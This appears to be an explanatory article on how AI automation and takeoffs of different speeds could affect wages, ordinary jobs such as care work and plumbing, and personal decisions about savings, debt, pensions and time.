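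A product that takes 100 one-hour tasks to make shows why the last 1 percent matters. A person working alone makes one in 100 hours. If machines do 99 of the tasks for almost nothing, the same person can make 100 products in 100 hours, and employers will compete to hire them because only a person can do the last task. Once a machine can also do that task for $1 an hour, no employer needs to pay a person more than $1 an hour.

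The forecasts depend on whether some work that the economy can't do without will always need a human. A law requiring a human judge for every criminal trial would create such work, but a mild preference for humans would not. Todd notes that most couples would like live musicians at their wedding, but most play a recording because it costs so much less. There would also have to be enough of this work to employ everyone, and people would have to be able to do it.

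Farming is a partial precedent for the more optimistic outcome. Almost everyone once worked on the land. In rich countries only a couple of percent of people now do, and incomes are around 100 times higher. But displaced farm workers could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, and full automation would leave no such jobs. Full automation has no precedent, so the tenfold rise and the crash in Epoch AI's model both depend on the model's assumptions. The model also describes average wages, which could rise tenfold while a copywriter's fell to almost nothing.

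The economist Anton Korinek focuses more on the order in which jobs would go. In his account, published by the Darden School of Business, machines took over much physical work during the industrial era, which made thinking scarcer and better paid, so governments told people to get an education. If AI takes over thinking, office workers lose out and physical work gains value. Companies then have an enormous incentive to build better robots, because a machine that replaces a care worker can sell for more when care workers earn more. Korinek doesn't claim to know when this will start, or even whether it will.

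The physical phase could last some years, because building enough robots takes time. Todd says factories make robots in the millions, while automating all manual work would take about a billion. If factories built 5 million suitable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass a billion in the eighth year. Very capable AI might speed up production. The care worker might have a decade of rising pay in a twenty-year takeoff, while in an eight-month takeoff most manual jobs would still exist when superintelligence arrived.

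### Ordinary jobs compared

The table covers work that people can enter without coding or management skills. The pay figures are rounded American medians for 2024 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and training times vary by country.

| Work | Pay a year | Training | Exposure to AI and robots | What may hold pay down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care of old or disabled people | $35,000 | Days to months | Low, because each body and room is different and mistakes injure people | Public budgets |
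| Plumbing and electrical work | $62,000 | Four or five years, mostly paid | Low in old buildings, higher on standardised new sites | A fall in building work |
| School teaching | $62,000 to $65,000 | Four or five years, mostly unpaid | Low for looking after a class, higher for explaining and marking | Public budgets, fewer pupils |
| Waiting tables | $34,000 | Days | Medium, since taking orders is easier to automate than hosting | Many new applicants |
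| Childcare | $32,000 | Weeks to two years | Low, as most parents want a person | What parents earn |

The jobs that are hardest to automate are mostly badly paid, and being hard to automate doesn't guarantee that their pay will rise. 80,000 Hours gives the example of nurses in Britain's National Health Service, whose numbers and pay the government largely decides. Much the same is true of staff in care homes that depend on public money. They will gain if a takeoff makes the country richer and the government spends some of that wealth on care, but they may keep their jobs and take a pay cut if tax revenue collapses because office workers have lost their wages.

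Waiting tables is a useful fallback for a few months, but a poor thing to rely on during mass unemployment, when unemployed office workers would apply for restaurant jobs just as they stopped eating out. People do eat out more as they get richer, and many prefer a human waiter. But 80,000 Hours expects pay to rise more for skills that take time to learn, and anybody can learn to wait tables in a week.

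AI is less likely to replace teachers than it would be if they only taught subject knowledge, because a classroom of twelve-year-olds needs an adult in it however good the tutoring software is. The main drawback is the long unpaid training. Someone considering teaching could work as a classroom assistant first, to find out whether they like the job before paying for a qualification.

Childcare, like the jobs mentioned earlier, should hold its value because customers want a human being. Todd calls these jobs "relational" and reports the economist Alex Imas's argument that they could expand massively. That seems plausible when the relationship itself matters, as it does between a toddler and a nursery worker, but less so when the customer mostly wants the result. A copywriter who knows a client's family business and argues with the owner about it offers something AI can't easily supply, but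 one who gets instructions by email and sends back text probably doesn't.

### Should anyone retrain as a plumber?

Todd advises most students who could do well-paid office work against learning a trade, even if manual work will last longer. He says they should start from what each job pays now and then adjust for automation. Office pay may fall and plumbers' pay may rise, but it could take a long time before plumbers earn more.

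How long it takes plumbers' pay to catch up with office pay depends on how fast each changes. Suppose an office job pays $80,000 and plumbing pays $62,000. If office pay falls by 1 percent a year and plumbers' pay rises by 2 percent, they will be equal after about eight and a half years. If office pay falls and plumbers' pay rises by 3 percent a year, it will take a little over four years, which is about when someone who started an apprenticeship today would qualify. The plumber would still have to make up for several years on an apprentice's wages. Todd would tell this student to look for office work that depends on social skills or messy judgement.

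His argument assumes that the student can get the office job. With a one-in-two chance of getting it, and bar work at $35,000 as the alternative, the expected pay is $57,500, which is less than the plumber's. Todd accepts that the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for somebody undecided between college and an apprenticeship, and the student may be in that position. The drop in junior hiring strengthens that case further, whatever caused it. An apprentice also earns while training, so they would have wasted less money on training than an undergraduate if takeoff came early.

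80,000 Hours thinks some trades have better prospects than plumbing. Electricians' wages in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, are 37 percent above the national average. Someone who fears AI companies are going too fast may not want to wire their buildings, but electricians can also work in homes and hospitals.

Retraining makes less sense for the other two. The copywriter would qualify at about 55 and have perhaps ten years left in a job that is hard on the knees. A quicker option is to move towards the parts of the present job that AI does badly, such as interviewing customers, checking claims and telling a client that an idea is bad. The care worker already does work that is hard to automate and mainly needs higher pay. A short qualification that leads to a higher pay grade could help within a year, though the care worker may want to ask the employer what the grade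 pays before enrolling.

### Savings, debt, shares and pensions

People who expect a takeoff disagree about money partly because they imagine takeoffs of different lengths. The entries below are rough judgements.

| | Eight months | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash savings | Cover the time before any government help arrives | Cover one or two periods without work | Run out unless wages or benefits replace them |
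| Debt | Payments continue after wages stop | The same, with some time to repay | A long burden if wages fall for good |
| Shares | Could soar or become worthless | May gain as companies replace staff | Could provide income if the law still protects owners |
| Pensions | Little use to anyone below pension age | Useful mainly to people near retirement | Matter to nearly everyone |

Cash is useful in all three columns, though it can't replace a lifetime of wages. Another reason to save more, according to Todd, is that people with savings depend less on the government to share out the wealth that AI creates.

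People who borrow and stop saving because they expect an early catastrophe may, if they are wrong, owe money just as their job disappears. Even if they are right and nobody collects the debt, they gain only a year or two of extra spending. Someone with $2,000 a month of living costs and $12,000 in the bank can last six months without wages, or five with another $400 a month in loan payments.

Pensions involve a similar bet. Suppose an employer matches a worker's contributions dollar for dollar, and there is a 30 percent chance that the pension will never be of any use. Each dollar the worker pays in still has an expected value of $1.40 (0.7 × 2), before any growth or tax. Keeping the dollar would be better only if the chance of the pension being useless exceeded 50 percent. But people usually can't spend a pension before a certain age, so it won't help the care worker through a bad year at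 38. The copywriter, who would be 68 at the end of the early, slow takeoff described at the beginning, may need theirs badly.

In rich countries, somewhat more than half of national income now goes to people for their work. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners of machines, land and companies. Some people therefore argue that capital will soon matter far more than wages, and that anyone who hasn't acquired some by then will belong to a "permanent underclass". Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) traces the idea to several essays, including one by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, and remarks that the people spreading it aren't poor.

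Even if the argument is right, it is little help to somebody with ordinary savings. At 5 percent a year, $20,000 earns $1,000. If a takeoff raised returns to 20 percent, it would earn $4,000, which still isn't enough to live on. Covering $24,000 a year at that rate would take $120,000, and the care worker will never have that much to invest. People who do have it can't know which companies will survive.

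Ownership also might not survive. *on owning galaxies* mocks the expectation that people will exchange their OpenAI shares for moons, and attributes it to a failure to imagine how strange the future could be. A common objection to relying on ownership is that voters can tax the owners and pay everyone an income if today's political order lasts, while shares may be worth nothing if it doesn't, because no court will enforce them.

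Parliament could vote for a basic income one year and halve it the next. Workers can now threaten to withdraw their labour, but they would lose that threat if nobody needed their work. This gives a care worker reason to take an interest in how governments will share out wealth before a takeoff happens, while voters and unions have more power. For somebody with a few thousand in the bank, a good law on this would be worth far more than any plausible return on their savings.

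### Using savings to free up time

Savings can also pay for useful work. In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, Raemon (2018) asked Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, what people should do if they wanted to donate to AI safety. Critch answered that anyone with three years of living costs saved should quit their job, study AI full-time, work out what to do and do it.

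Raemon thought this a little extreme and added several conditions. The three years had to be comfortable, and they were meant to give the person six months to two years to learn without worrying about money, not to be used up entirely. The person also had to be good at directing their own studies, and shouldn't abandon plans that seemed about as important. Critch thought that taking the time would also benefit the person, who would otherwise find the coming changes bewildering.

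When readers asked what a purely self-interested person should do, Raemon gave off-the-cuff answers that he didn't attribute to Critch. He thought that if takeoff was even moderately fast, such a person could do little except help it go well, so selfish and unselfish plans might be the same. If it took one to four decades, owning part of the right companies might help someone live well in the meantime. He also suggested getting used to the idea that the world might change dramatically. He had very little confidence in these answers and gave them years before ChatGPT, so they are interesting mainly as an early attempt to plan for a slow takeoff.

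One critic said Critch's advice would select people who had money and could work alone for long periods, and miss talented people who had neither advantage. The critic also said it asked individuals to take a financial risk for everyone else's benefit. The objection applies strongly to the care worker. If they spend $24,000 a year and can save $100 a month, they would need 60 years to save three years' living costs and five years to save three months' costs.

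The advice also depends on timing. Someone who quit in 2018 and lived on three years of savings would have run out of money in 2021, before most of the public had heard of language models. That would have been fine if they had found work in the field by then, but someone who was only waiting for the takeoff would have had to go back to their old job with nothing saved.

A smaller reserve can still free up months of time. Suppose somebody earns and spends $2,000 a month after tax and has saved $12,000. They could stop work for six months and have about 130 working days for a campaign, a course or a job search. Or they could work four days a week instead of five. If their pay fell by a fifth, they would need $400 a month from their savings, which would last 30 months. That would also free about 130 days, and they would keep their job.

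The part-time plan suits the care worker better if the employer agrees, because they keep their regular shifts and any employer pension contribution. Stopping work completely makes more sense for someone who thinks very little time is left, because with eight months until takeoff, one free day a week adds up to only about 35 days. But either plan uses up the whole reserve, which the person may need if they lose their job to AI. Spending half of it would pay for about 65 days and leave three months' living costs, less than the six-month limit suggested earlier for a job search. Someone who wants to keep to that limit would have to save more first.

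Savings can make someone more useful even if they are never spent. The copywriter could accept a three-month contract with a campaign group without knowing what came next, or turn down a client whose advertisements they thought dishonest. The student could take a badly paid job in a councillor's office. An AI company employee with a year's living costs saved can report a danger without first working out how to pay next month's rent.
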